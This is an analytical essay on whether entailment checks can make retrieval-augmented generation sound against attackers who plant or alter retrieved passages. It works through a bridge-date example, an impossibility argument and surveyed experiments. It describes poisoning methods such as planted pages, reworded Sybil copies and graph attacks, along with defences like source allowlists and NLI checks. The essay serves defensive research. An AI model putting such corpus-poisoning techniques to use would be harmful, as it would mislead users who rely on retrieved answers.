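# Can entailment checks on retrieved documents guarantee a true answer? Soundness under attack

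## Retrieved evidence, entailment checks and the meaning of soundness

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Without the documents, the model has only what it learned in training, and it often fills gaps with invented details. Fetching documents reduces this problem, but the model can still add details that none of them contain. Many systems therefore add a final component that checks whether the documents entail the answer, meaning that the answer must be true if the documents are.

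However, the documents may come from anyone, and an outsider who can put a page where the system will find it controls part of the evidence. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, describes the document collection as a particularly exposed target. Whether an entailment check can provide a proven guarantee under such an attack depends first on what the guarantee is supposed to rule out.

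### From question to verdict

In an invented example, someone asks what year a bridge opened, and the true answer is 1932. The system retrieves ten pieces of text, called passages.

| Number of passages | Opening year in the text | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1932 | honest |
| 1 | 1923 | honest but mistaken |
| 1 | none (irrelevant to the question) | honest |
| 2 | 1952 | planted by the attacker |

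"Honest" means only that the attacker does not control the passage. The writer of the 1923 passage may have swapped two digits. Nobody running the system can see the right-hand column, so the designer has to assume something about it. Here the designer assumes that the attacker controls at most two of the ten retrieved passages. This limit is called the attacker budget and written k′, and the number of retrieved passages is written k, so k′ = 2 and k = 10. Three passages still have a wrong year because the budget does not limit honest errors.

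In the standard retrieval design that Tran and colleagues describe, an encoder turns the question and every document into vectors (lists of numbers), a function scores how similar each document's vector is to the question's, and the retriever returns the k documents with the highest scores. The language model then drafts an answer from the question, those k documents and an instruction. The similarity score does not measure reliability, so a planted page about the bridge can rank as high as a genuine one.

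Suppose the draft reads: "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries two railway tracks." The passages might support only one of these two facts, so the system splits the draft into claims, each a single checkable statement. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a method that first decides whether a sentence contains anything checkable, then breaks it into minimal units that a reader can understand on their own. "It carries two tracks" would not qualify, because the claim alone doesn't show what "it" refers to. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, take care to preserve negations, quantities and dates in this step, and they withhold the passages from the model that does the splitting so that the evidence cannot influence the wording of the claims.

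The entailment checker then tests each claim. Yu and colleagues give the example of an answer about a free software trial, which yields five claims. The source text contradicts two of them, that the policy covers all users and that nobody needs to verify their identity. One sentence directly supports a third, that the trial lasts 14 days. The fourth concerns priority email support, which the text doesn't mention. The fifth, that verified new users can get one seven-day extension, follows only from three separate sentences combined. A check on small chunks of the text missed it, so Yu and colleagues run a further check against the whole text.

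*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) shows how much an entailment checker loses by reading passages one at a time when a question's answer depends on more than one paragraph. On HotpotQA questions, entailment scores for single passages separated useful passages from useless ones with an AUC of 0.643, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.881 when the checker read both necessary paragraphs together.

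In the last step, the system accepts the answer, refuses it because the passages contradict it, or abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or to accept an answer. Yu and colleagues flag the whole answer if one claim fails. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, decide claim by claim. Their method collects the passages that score high enough as support and, separately, those that score high enough as contradiction. If both sets are empty, it abstains. If only one has members, that set decides the verdict. If both have members, the method compares the strongest passage from each. So if six passages supported the claim that the bridge opened in 1932 and three contradicted it, the method would ignore those counts, and one emphatically worded planted passage could decide the verdict.

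### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Three kinds of system serve as entailment checkers: natural language inference (NLI) models, which are classifiers trained for this one task; general language models used as judges; and logic solvers. NLI models usually choose among three labels. For example, a passage stating that a bridge opened to traffic in May 1932 *entails* the claim that it opened in 1932, *contradicts* the claim that it opened in 1952, and is *neutral* towards the claim that it carries two railway tracks, which could be true or false whatever the opening date. Entailment doesn't have to hold in reverse, so the claim that the bridge opened in 1932 does not entail that it opened in May 1932.

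The labels owe much of their present form to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 crowd workers read captions of photographs and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 labelled pairs of sentences. Four more people then labelled each pair in a sample of about a tenth. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%. These models therefore learn a looser relation than logical entailment, one that holds, roughly, when a typical reader of the text would conclude that the claim is most likely true. A theorem that treats entailment as a sharp yes or no idealises what the classifier computes.

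Bowman and colleagues also had difficulty deciding when two sentences contradict each other, a problem that applies to conflicting documents too. A sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both are about the same boat. Likewise, the years 1932 and 1952 conflict only if both passages concern the same opening of the same bridge, since bridges do reopen after rebuilding. In the invented case, all the dates are for the original opening.

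A general language model needs instructions to do this job. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) instructs its judge, Gemma-4-31B, to decide only whether the source document supports a statement. Every fact in the statement must appear in the document or follow directly from it, and the judge must answer No if the statement adds a detail, "even a plausible one". The judge may not use outside knowledge, so even if it had learned the bridge's true date in training, it would still have to pass "1952" when the document gives 1952.

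### Soundness and completeness

Both words come from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a verifier with limited computing power can check statements put forward by an untrusted prover with unlimited power. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, write out the two conditions with their quantifiers:

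- **Completeness:** there is a prover such that, for every true statement, Pr[verifier accepts] ≥ 1 − ε_c.
- **Soundness:** for every prover and every false statement, Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ ε_s.

Their example concerns two graphs, a graph being a set of points joined by lines. The prover asserts that the two differ in structure, not just in how their points are labelled. The verifier secretly picks one graph at random, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs differ in structure, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they have the same structure, the scrambled copy could equally have come from either, so any prover has only a half chance of guessing right. The chance that a false assertion survives twenty independent rounds is below one in a million.

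That bound holds for every possible cheating prover because it depends on the verifier's hidden coin tosses, not on assumptions about how the prover behaves. An ordinary NLI model makes no random choices, so a planted passage that fools it once will fool it every time, and repeating the check doesn't help.

For RAG, the place of the dishonest prover goes to an attacker drawn from a declared class. Call the class 𝒜. In the bridge case it contains everyone who can write at most two of the ten retrieved passages, in any words they like. Soundness at level ε then means:

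for every attacker A in 𝒜, Pr[the answer is bad and the verifier accepts it] ≤ ε

The probability is over the questions and any randomness in the system. The definition fixes the verifier and ε before the attacker chooses an attack, so the attacker may study the verifier and pick whatever works best against it. An average over attacks gives a much weaker guarantee. If ninety-nine out of a hundred attacks never succeed and one succeeds on every question, the average failure rate is 1%, but the verifier is not sound at any level below 100%, because a competent attacker will use the attack that works.

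A small ε can also be misleading when the verifier accepts few answers. If ε is 1% and the verifier accepts 5% of answers, up to one in five accepted answers may be bad.

The class 𝒜 can limit computing power as well as access to documents. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses "interactive proof" when the soundness bound holds against provers with unlimited computing power, and "interactive argument" when it holds only against provers that run in polynomial time, roughly those whose computations stay feasible as problems grow.

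Completeness, carried over in the same way, is a lower bound on how often the verifier accepts a good answer. It is needed because soundness alone is trivial to achieve. A verifier that rejects every answer never accepts a bad one, so it has ε = 0 against every attacker, with no assumptions about budgets or retrieval. But it also rejects every correct answer, such as 1932 for the year the bridge opened.

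Milder versions of this useless verifier occur in practice. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, had language models explain strategic decisions in Formula 1 races, where timing data give a complete list of the facts an explanation should mention. In Portuguese, the model with the highest share of supported claims (0.89) covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and came last among the general-purpose models once the score included coverage. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47 when models were told to state every fact they could support.

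*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the terms completeness and soundness to the training of RAG systems. A language model, Arthur, answers from text prepared by either a helpful program, Merlin, or a hostile one, Morgana, without being told which. Completeness error is the rate at which Arthur fails to answer correctly from Merlin's text. Soundness error is the rate at which Morgana's text leads Arthur to a wrong answer, and refusals don't count as soundness errors. Given hostile text, models gave wrong answers 25 to 60 percentage points less often after this training than before it.

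These are error rates on a set of test cases against one particular Morgana, which is a much weaker result than soundness against a class of attackers. Finding the most damaging text would mean trying exponentially many combinations, so Deiseroth and colleagues score words or sentences one at a time. Their Morgana also only masks parts of the retrieved text, while the bridge attacker writes a new passage.

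A language model used as a verifier may accept flawed arguments and reject good ones when it is near the limit of its competence, so *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes no formal claim of soundness or completeness. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the verifier's verdicts fell nearly to chance level.

### Unsupported or false

In the definition of soundness, a "bad" answer can mean one that the retrieved text does not support or one that is false. The text supports a claim if it entails it, whether or not the claim is true.

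Research on entailment checking mostly, and deliberately, treats soundness as support by the source rather than truth. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define support by asking whether a hearer would agree to "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. They do not judge whether s is factual, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate measure. If a planted page says that a bridge opened in 1952, a hearer can correctly agree to "According to this page, the bridge opened in 1952", even if the date is false. Jenkins and Cardei attach a similar warning to their own theorem, under the heading "Inclusion is not truth".

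Neither reading of soundness implies the other. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that an answer can be grounded in its source but wrong because the source is wrong, or correct without any support from the sources provided. If the retriever had returned only the irrelevant passage, "1932" would have been true but unsupported. A verifier that is sound about support must reject that answer, while one that is sound about truth may accept it. Anyone with the passages can check whether they support a claim, but establishing that the claim is true also requires an assumption about where the passages came from, such as the budget of two.

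### Every attack or the average case

Guarantees also differ in what they cover. A certificate is a computed guarantee that a property holds for every attack in a specified set. In the bridge example, a certificate might guarantee that the system answers 1932 whatever the attacker writes in any two of the ten passages. This guarantee applies to one question and these ten passages, and it is not probabilistic.

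A statistical guarantee bounds an error rate over many cases. The designer tunes a threshold using past questions with known answers, and a theorem then limits how often the system errs on new ones, say to 5%. The theorem assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint distribution. The bound does not guarantee a correct answer in any single case, so the bridge may be among the 5%.

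Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, rank neither the certificate nor the statistical bound above the other: "Neither orders the other." Certificates fail when the declared set is the wrong one. In the bridge example, a third planted passage would be enough to put the attack outside that set. Statistical guarantees fail when new cases stop resembling the old ones, and an attacker can cause this by planting pages after the designer has set the threshold.

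## Why a correct entailment check can pass a false answer

An entailment check bears on the truth of an answer only through an argument with three premises:

1. The claim that the checker tests means the same as the answer.
2. The checker accepts the claim only if the text entails it.
3. The text is true.

An answer that passes an entailment check is true if the checked claim means the same as the answer, the retrieved passage entails the claim, and the passage is true. Any of these conditions can fail without the others. A system might drop the word "not" while splitting an answer into claims, so that the claim no longer matches the answer, and checkers sometimes accept claims that the text doesn't entail. But an attacker who can write a passage doesn't need either error. Suppose the attacker plants the false passage "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1952", and the language model drafts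 the answer 1952 from it. The claim matches the answer and the passage entails it, so a checker that never makes a mistake about entailment has to accept it. A poor checker might reject the claim by accident, so improving the checker can make the attack more reliable.

In the bridge example, the ten passages cannot all be true, since they give three different opening years. In classical logic, inconsistent statements entail every claim, so it is useless to ask what all ten passages jointly entail. The system has to choose which passages to rely on, and the premise that the text is true then applies to those passages. Entailment doesn't help it choose. Jenkins and Cardei call a claim "faithfully supported" if the retrieved passages contain enough evidence to entail it and "refuted" if they contain enough to contradict it. Both "1932" and "1952" meet both definitions here.

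This failure has already happened outside the laboratory. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the BBC reporter Thomas Germain put an invented page on his own website, titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then credited him with the skill. An entailment check against that page would have correctly passed the answer, because the page supported it.

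### Two worlds with the same passages

Without further assumptions, no verifier, however sophisticated, can work out from the passages which ones are true. The proof compares two possible worlds in which the same question retrieves the same ten passages.

| Passages | If the bridge opened in 1932 | If the bridge opened in 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 giving 1932 | honest and correct | planted |
| 2 giving 1952 | planted | honest and correct |
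| 1 giving 1923 | honest but mistaken | honest but mistaken |
| 1 irrelevant | honest | honest |

The wording, the order and the similarity scores are identical in both worlds. The worlds differ only in the history of the bridge and in who wrote eight passages, and the system has no access to either.

Let p be the probability that the system proposes the answer 1932 and the verifier accepts it. This probability depends on the question, the passages and any coin tosses inside the system, none of which differ between the worlds, so p is the same in both. In the 1952 world the answer 1932 is false, so soundness about truth at level ε requires p ≤ ε. The system therefore accepts 1932 with probability at most ε in the 1932 world too, where it is true. If ε is 1%, for example, the system accepts the true year at most 1% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the answer 1952 with the worlds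 swapped.

Even when soundness is averaged over questions, average completeness is still at most ε, because an unrestricted attacker can set up such a pair of worlds for every question. Any verifier that is sound about truth against every attacker is therefore close to the useless verifier that rejects everything.

The proof does not depend on how good the entailment checker is. Even with a larger model, a logic solver or unlimited computing power, p would be the same in both worlds. The checker can still be sound about support, because the correct verdict on support depends only on the passages and is the same in both worlds.

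*Post-Audit Mirage* proves a theorem of the same form about a different problem, and it includes abstention. In *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026), an auditor must decide whether to deploy an AI agent, using records that look identical for a safe agent and a harmful one. The paper presents the theorem as an application of a standard argument. For the bridge, suppose the system answers 1932 with probability a, answers 1952 with probability b, and abstains with probability r, where a + b + r = 1. It errs with probability a in the 1952 world and b in the 1932 world. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so

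max(a, b) ≥ (1 − r) / 2

A system that never abstains is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. To keep its error rate at or below 1% in both worlds, it must abstain at least 98% of the time.

The proof uses an attacker who can write six of the ten passages. Limiting the attacker to two passages rules this out, so guarantees of truth have to rest on some such limit. The proof also assumes that the system has no information beyond the passages and that accepting true answers matters. The three obvious ways to avoid its conclusion are to use what the model already knows, to use the identity of the sources, and to abstain often. A recent experiment gives evidence on the last two, and it also shows how informative a checker's confidence is when some of the text is false.

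### The building-regulations experiment

In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (November 2026), Yingyan He attacked a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. The experiment was pre-registered, with its hypotheses and thresholds recorded before the first attack. The system, LightRAG, is open-source software that answers from pieces of text and from a graph of entities and relations it builds from the documents. Most of the 150 questions have checkable values as answers, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

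With five planted passages per question and no defence, the text attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%, against a recorded threshold of 10%. An attack counted as a success only if, in at least two of three runs, the answer lacked every correct value, contained the attacker's value and was not a refusal. About six in ten answers lacked the correct value, whether or not they met the other conditions. The planted passages did not displace the genuine ones. Answers cited about seven genuine references on average when there were five planted passages, compared with about 3.5 when there was one, so the model usually had genuine evidence as well.

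The thesis then tested three defences in every combination: a filter on where documents come from, a check on the graph, and an NLI check of each sentence in the answer against its cited evidence. These tests used a different attack, aimed at the graph. Without any defence, it succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions. The defence tests covered 72 attacked questions and 78 untouched ones, with three runs of each.

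When the NLI check ran without the source filter, 115 wrong answers passed it, and 110 of these cited a planted passage. The checker's mean confidence was 0.74 on those wrong answers and 0.64 on correct ones. Its confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones far worse than chance (AUC 0.21), but did so fairly well among the passed answers that cited no planted passage (AUC 0.81). Yingyan He concludes that the confidence measures how well the cited evidence supports an answer, not whether the answer is true.

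The three-premise argument predicts this result, since the planted text entailed the wrong answers and the checker detected the entailment. The experiment covers one system with one language model and an index of two large documents, so the exact figures may not carry over to the open web. Some of the wrong answers may not have repeated the attacker's value, because an answer missing any of the correct values was also scored as wrong.

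### Using what the model already knows

A language model may have learned in training that the bridge opened in 1932. If what it learned depends on when the bridge really opened, the model has different information in the two worlds, and the proof does not apply.

*TRIS* (2026), a defence with three layers of filtering, relies partly on this. With one to five planted documents per question, attacks succeeded up to 66% of the time on the undefended system and below 10% on the defended one. But the contradiction check is only as reliable as the verifier's own knowledge of the true answer, which the paper calls a structural property of the design. This is a problem because people add retrieval to a system largely for questions that the model can't answer from memory. The verifier was GPT-3.5-turbo, and the paper makes no formal claim about attackers.

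Tests on fact-checking systems show the limits of a model's knowledge. In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave fact-checkers 638 claims with three documents each and replaced none, one, two or all three documents with planted ones. The fact-checkers chose among six labels, from true through several degrees of half-truth to false, plus "uncertain". Each fact-checker combined one of two models, GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with one of four checking methods. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct labels under the most damaging of the four attacks.

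| Planted documents out of three | GPT-5.4, single judgement | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, single judgement | Average of all eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 53 | 51 |
| 1 | 39 | 39 | 28 |
| 2 | 33 | 30 | 21 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

One planted document out of three cut average accuracy by almost half. With all three planted, it fell below the 17% expected from random guessing among six labels, so the planted text was pushing verdicts toward wrong labels, not just making them random. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy partly to the models' prior knowledge and partly to their rejection of passages that didn't make sense. Splitting a claim into separate facts gave no general protection. Under the same attack, GPT-5.4's accuracy with one such method fell from 49% to 4%, as one would expect if the problem is in the evidence and not in how the system interprets the claim.

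*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often planted passages reverse a verdict. The claims came from four collections covering general knowledge, science, climate and health, and GPT-4o had judged them all correctly from honest evidence. With five planted passages per claim, an average of 86% of verdicts across eleven models flipped to the attacker's choice when the system retrieved five passages. When it retrieved ten, at least half of them honest, 75% flipped. A single planted passage in a collection of 5.4 million flipped 58% of LLaMA3.3-70B's general-knowledge verdicts. These models are now old. The newer ones that Wang and colleagues tested still lost much of their accuracy to planted evidence, though the two studies' figures measure different things.

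Searching further did not help. Wu and colleagues also attacked an agent that wrote its own search queries and collected evidence in several rounds, and the attack succeeded on 88 to 94% of claims. The agent's collection contained the planted passages, so extra searches could retrieve more of them.

A separate test by Wu and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on memory. Before the attack, GPT-4o judged general-knowledge claims twice, once from memory and once with honest passages, and the researchers sorted the claims by those judgments. The system then retrieved ten passages, five of them planted.

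| GPT-4o's verdicts before the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|
| correct both times | 52% |
| "supported" one time, "refuted" the other | 75% |
| "not enough information" both times | 98% |

Knowing the answer therefore cut the attacker's success roughly in half, which helps but falls far short of a guarantee. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where accuracy fell as planted evidence increased and claims without enough genuine evidence were especially vulnerable.

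An attacker can also corrupt what a model learns in training. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, planted text only in the evidence used to train a fact-checking classifier and left the test evidence clean. In the worst case, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, dropped by 46.9%, from 0.280 to 0.148. This was a single training run on a task where even the clean classifier did badly. Still, a guarantee that relies on the model's knowledge needs its own assumption about the training data, and that assumption is harder to state than a limit of two passages out of ten.

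### Using the identity of the source

*Socrates-RAG* (2026) tests systems on 48 fictional worlds, each with an invented person whose papers are kept in a particular archive and vault, so no model can know the answer from training. The system starts with two coordinated pages that name the same wrong archive and vault, and a search can return three more. The correct location is in a signed record from a curator and, in half of the worlds, in a second signed record that the system must find by following the first.

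The two-worlds proof fails if records carry a signature that the attacker cannot forge. Suppose the county archive signs its records, and one signed record gives 1932 as the year the bridge opened. In the 1952 world, the attacker would have to forge that record to make the passages match, and can't. But the signature establishes only who wrote the record, and an archivist can swap two digits by mistake. The verifier still has to assume that the archive's records are correct. That is a narrower assumption than that the text is true, and someone can at least investigate whether a named source is reliable.

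People informally consider who is making a claim and why. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain points out that a search engine sends readers to his website, where they may well think "maybe he's biased". A chatbot may repeat his boast without showing where it came from. He also cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product of some kind cited a company's own blog post ranking itself first. An ordinary NLI model receives only a passage and a claim, without information about who published the passage or what they had to gain.

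The building-regulations experiment tested a simple form of source identity. Its filter compared each document with a list of approved files and their digital fingerprints, and ranked pieces of unlisted documents too low to be included in the text given to the model. It did not judge whether any document was true. Used alone, the filter reduced the graph attack's success rate from 15.7% to 2.3%. Correct answers to the attacked questions rose from 42% to 86%, and the system refused none of them. Accuracy on untouched questions did not fall, although another version of the filter, which used a different route through the graph, lost 32 points on a clean index. No other defence in the experiment came close to these results.

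The approved-list filter also leaked. In the few attacks that still succeeded, the answers cited no planted passage. In two such cases where the thesis recorded the full text given to the model, the false claim had come through LightRAG's graph, whose descriptions don't record which documents they came from. A genuine amendment to the regulations got through the same way. The system answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly even though the document was not on the approved list, compared with 3 of 20 when the amendment was absent from the index. A filter without the leak would presumably have stopped the planted claims, but it would also have made the system useless for questions about the amendment until someone added it to the list. Establishing what is true would then depend on deciding which documents to approve, and the entailment checker has no part in that decision.

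### Refusing to answer

The two-worlds proof allows a system to avoid false answers by abstaining, but the system then gives up correct answers too. The building-regulations experiment shows how large that loss can be. In the four combinations that included the NLI check, the system refused between 69% and 80% of the attacked questions. With the NLI check as the only defence, attack success fell from 15.7% to 4.6%, but accuracy on the untouched questions fell from 90% to 15%, a loss of 74 points. The smallest such loss among the four combinations was 58 points. On attacked questions, the system answered correctly 5% of the time with the NLI check alone, compared with 42% with no defence.

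In the main set of runs, every one of these refusals followed a neutral verdict, meaning the checker couldn't confirm a sentence, and it never reported a contradiction. Much of this happened because LightRAG cites whole files, which made the checker compare each sentence with many unrelated pieces of text and reject almost anything they did not literally state. The refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of how a well-built NLI check would behave. A better check would refuse fewer honest answers, but it would be no more likely to refuse an answer that a planted passage plainly entails.

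The system could instead abstain when the language model reports low confidence. Yingyan He asked the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, this time under the text attack and with no defence. On the clean index, 91% of answers rated 5 were correct. On the attacked questions, the model rated 134 answers 5, but only 12% of them were correct. A rule that accepted only answers rated 5 would have let through most of the errors on the attacked questions.

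Another rule would be to abstain whenever passages disagree. In the bridge example, the system would then decline to answer. This is safe, but it means an attacker can stop the system from answering any question by planting one contradictory passage. The rule offers no protection when the retriever returns only planted passages, because those can all agree.

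## What must be assumed about the attacker and the retriever

The bridge example assumes that the attacker controls at most two of the ten retrieved passages. Such a limit must follow from further assumptions about how attackers get pages into the collection and how the retriever ranks those pages.

### Counting planted passages

The budget k′ comes from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces RobustRAG, a defence with certificates against an attacker who controls up to k′ of the k retrieved passages. Most of the paper's tests use k′ = 1 and k = 10, because an attacker is unlikely to compromise all of a search engine's top-ranked websites.

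Studies of attacks often count the documents an attacker plants or alters in the whole collection instead. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports tests with 10 or 50 planted documents in collections of millions, and measures the share of questions for which at least one planted document reaches the top 20. In *FlippedRAG* (2025), the attacker may alter at most N documents in the collection.

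A limit on the collection says little about the retrieved list. If the attacker plants m passages in the collection, then

k′ ≤ min(m, k)

and nothing stronger follows without an assumption about ranking. Ten planted passages in a million make up 0.001% of the collection, but they fill the whole list if they score above everything else. Attackers can write text for exactly that purpose. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) showed that a small number of optimised passages could mislead the best vector-based retrievers of the time, even on questions from subject areas that the attack had not used.

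If m is two, the attacker can occupy at most two places. But m counts passages, and many systems split long documents into passages, so one planted document may supply several. On the open web, nobody can enforce a limit on m.

*ProGRank* (2026) describes a method that rescores passages to keep planted ones out of the top k. Such a change to the retriever may lower the number that get through in tests, but a certificate requires a guaranteed upper bound on that number. One way to get a bound would be to accept at most one passage per publisher and assume that the attacker controls at most k′ publishers. That assumption fails if the attacker can easily set up new publishers.

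### What the attacker can do

Xiang and colleagues distinguish between injecting passages and modifying them. Injecting k′ passages pushes k′ honest ones out of the retrieved list but cannot change the remaining passages or their relative order. In a modification attack, the attacker rewrites k′ passages already in the list.

Modifying passages can do more damage than injecting the same number. Suppose the retriever returns six genuine passages that give 1932, followed by four irrelevant ones. Injecting two passages that give 1952 pushes out two irrelevant ones, leaving six passages for 1932 and two for 1952. Rewriting two of the 1932 passages to give 1952 leaves four against two. A certificate against injection therefore doesn't cover a collection that includes a wiki anyone can edit.

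A planted passage may mislead the model, which *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) calls context contamination, or push out a passage the model needed, which it calls information starvation. The paper's experiments isolate contamination by retrieving six passages instead of five, so that the planted one displaces nothing. A deployed system normally retrieves a fixed number of passages, so its users face both effects.

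Assumptions about what the attacker knows also vary. Xiang and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything, including the defence, the model's weights, the document collection and the user's question, because stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences tested only against weaker ones. The attacker in *FlippedRAG* has no inside knowledge but can query the system without limit, and so can try many wordings and keep the one that works. A guarantee that depends on keeping the defence secret is therefore fragile.

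Assumptions about the attacker's aim are easier to overlook. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that looks for contradictions between the answers that different documents lead to. The proof assumes that an NLI model will usually find a contradiction between an honest document's answer and a planted one's. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants a specific output, such as a mention of their own product, has to diverge from the honest documents. This is true of an attacker who plants 1952 as the year the bridge opened. But a planted page could correctly say that the bridge opened in 1932 and falsely add that it is closed to lorries. If no honest passage mentions lorries, the page doesn't contradict any of them.

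### Enough useful honest passages

Xiang and colleagues sort retrieved passages into three groups: honest and useful, honest but not useful, and malicious. They argue that a robust answer is feasible only when the useful honest passages outnumber the malicious ones. Otherwise, even a person relying only on the passages could not answer reliably. They set aside what the reader or the model already knows.

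An honest majority of retrieved passages is therefore not enough. In the bridge example, six useful passages outnumber two planted ones. For an obscure footbridge, only one of the eight honest passages might be useful, with the other seven about different bridges. The two planted passages would then determine the answer, even though k′ is the same. Xiang and colleagues don't try to certify answers to such questions.

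The two-worlds proof explains the threshold. If two honest passages give 1932 and two planted ones give 1952, there is another possible world in which the 1952 passages are honest and the 1932 passages are planted, and the attacker still stays within the budget of two. Six passages giving 1932 could not all be planted within that budget.

However, all six could also be honest and mistaken. If the bridge really opened in 1952 and six websites repeat the same misprint, the passages look the same and the attacker has planted nothing. Xiang and colleagues' three groups have no place for an honest passage with a wrong answer, but a guarantee of truth has to limit these as well. Suppose c retrieved passages give the correct answer, and at most h honest ones agree on any single wrong answer. The attacker can add k′ passages to that wrong answer, so the correct one is sure to stay ahead only if

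c > h + k′

In the bridge example, c is 6, h is 1 and k′ is 2, so the condition holds. If there were instead five correct passages and three honest ones that repeated the 1923 error, an attacker could create a five-to-five tie by planting two more passages with the 1923 date.

### Copies of one source

Honest sites can also copy planted text. Suppose an attacker plants one page about the bridge, nine other sites copy its date in good faith, and the retriever returns all ten. The attacker controls one site but has determined the date in ten passages, so for a guarantee of truth, k′ is 10, not 1. Similarly, if all six passages giving 1932 come from one encyclopedia entry, an attacker who alters that entry before the sites copy it corrupts all six.

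Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a formal account of when a further report adds evidence. In computer security, a Sybil attack is one in which a single participant poses as many. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports already received and Z a new report. Bara calls Z an epistemic Sybil if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reveals about Θ once R is known. Bara proves that no method that uses only the reports can always distinguish copying from independent confirmation. The same reports can arise either way, but they justify more confidence when the confirmation is independent.

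Bara tested this with over 20,000 calls to a language model that wrote and read reports on synthetic documents. When 32 reports came from one source, a method that treated them as independent became badly overconfident. Its estimated ranges contained the true value 26% of the time, compared with 94% for a single report. The problem disappeared when the number of sources rose to 16 and the number of reports stayed the same.

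Grouping similar reports did not recover the sources. Changing the style of the reports shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of true sources shifted it by only 0.04. Copies are sometimes useful, since comparing several readings of one document can correct reading errors, though not errors in the document itself.

Lee and Kim (2026) turned this weakness into an attack in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*. For each question, they generated six passages that supported the same false answer in different words. A filter that looked for shared words flagged every set of near-identical copies but none of the reworded sets. A filter based on similarity of meaning caught 98.6% of the reworded sets but also flagged 12.1% of legitimate pairs of passages on the same topic. With a stricter threshold that cut false alarms to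 0.2%, it caught only 2% of the reworded sets.

Lee and Kim then gave Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, ten passages for each of 500 questions. In each set, six passages were planted, two supported the correct answer and two were filler.

| Planted passages | Correct | Attacker's answer | Abstained | Some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
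| reworded | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

Rewording made the attacker's answer almost six times as common, but correct answers were scarce with or without it. The scoring required an exact match, so some of the answers counted as "other" were probably correct but worded differently. These tests also had two useful passages against six planted ones, which does not meet the feasibility condition, so no certificate based on that condition could cover them.

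To count sources instead of passages, the system needs a trustworthy record of where each report came from. Bara warns that even this record shows only which reports share a source. How strongly those reports depend on the source must still be assumed.

### Whether to trust the ranking

Xiang and colleagues argue that attackers can manipulate both search rankings and timestamps, so their defence does not give more weight to the top results.

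Shen and colleagues take the opposite view, although three of them (Xiang, Wu and Mittal) also worked on RobustRAG. They point out that search engine companies have spent more than two decades building defences against people who try to inflate a website's rank. An attacker has to get past those defences before the language model reads the planted page. They also argue that higher-ranked documents are generally of higher quality, and that lower-ranked ones are noisier and easier to corrupt.

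Xiang and colleagues justify a small k′ by saying that the search engine is trusted, so both groups rely on the retriever to keep most planted pages out. They disagree about a narrower question, whether the order of the remaining pages means anything. Shen and colleagues' main theorem doesn't depend on the order either, because it assumes a limit on how many documents the attacker corrupts but not on where they rank. Their basic algorithm uses rank only to choose between equally large sets of consistent documents.

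Shen and colleagues' case is strongest for large web search engines. A company that runs an ordinary vector-based retriever over its own files doesn't have the spam defences that those engines have built up over two decades. Even on the web, an attacker needs little skill to get a planted page ranked first when hardly anyone else has written about the subject, as with the invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists.

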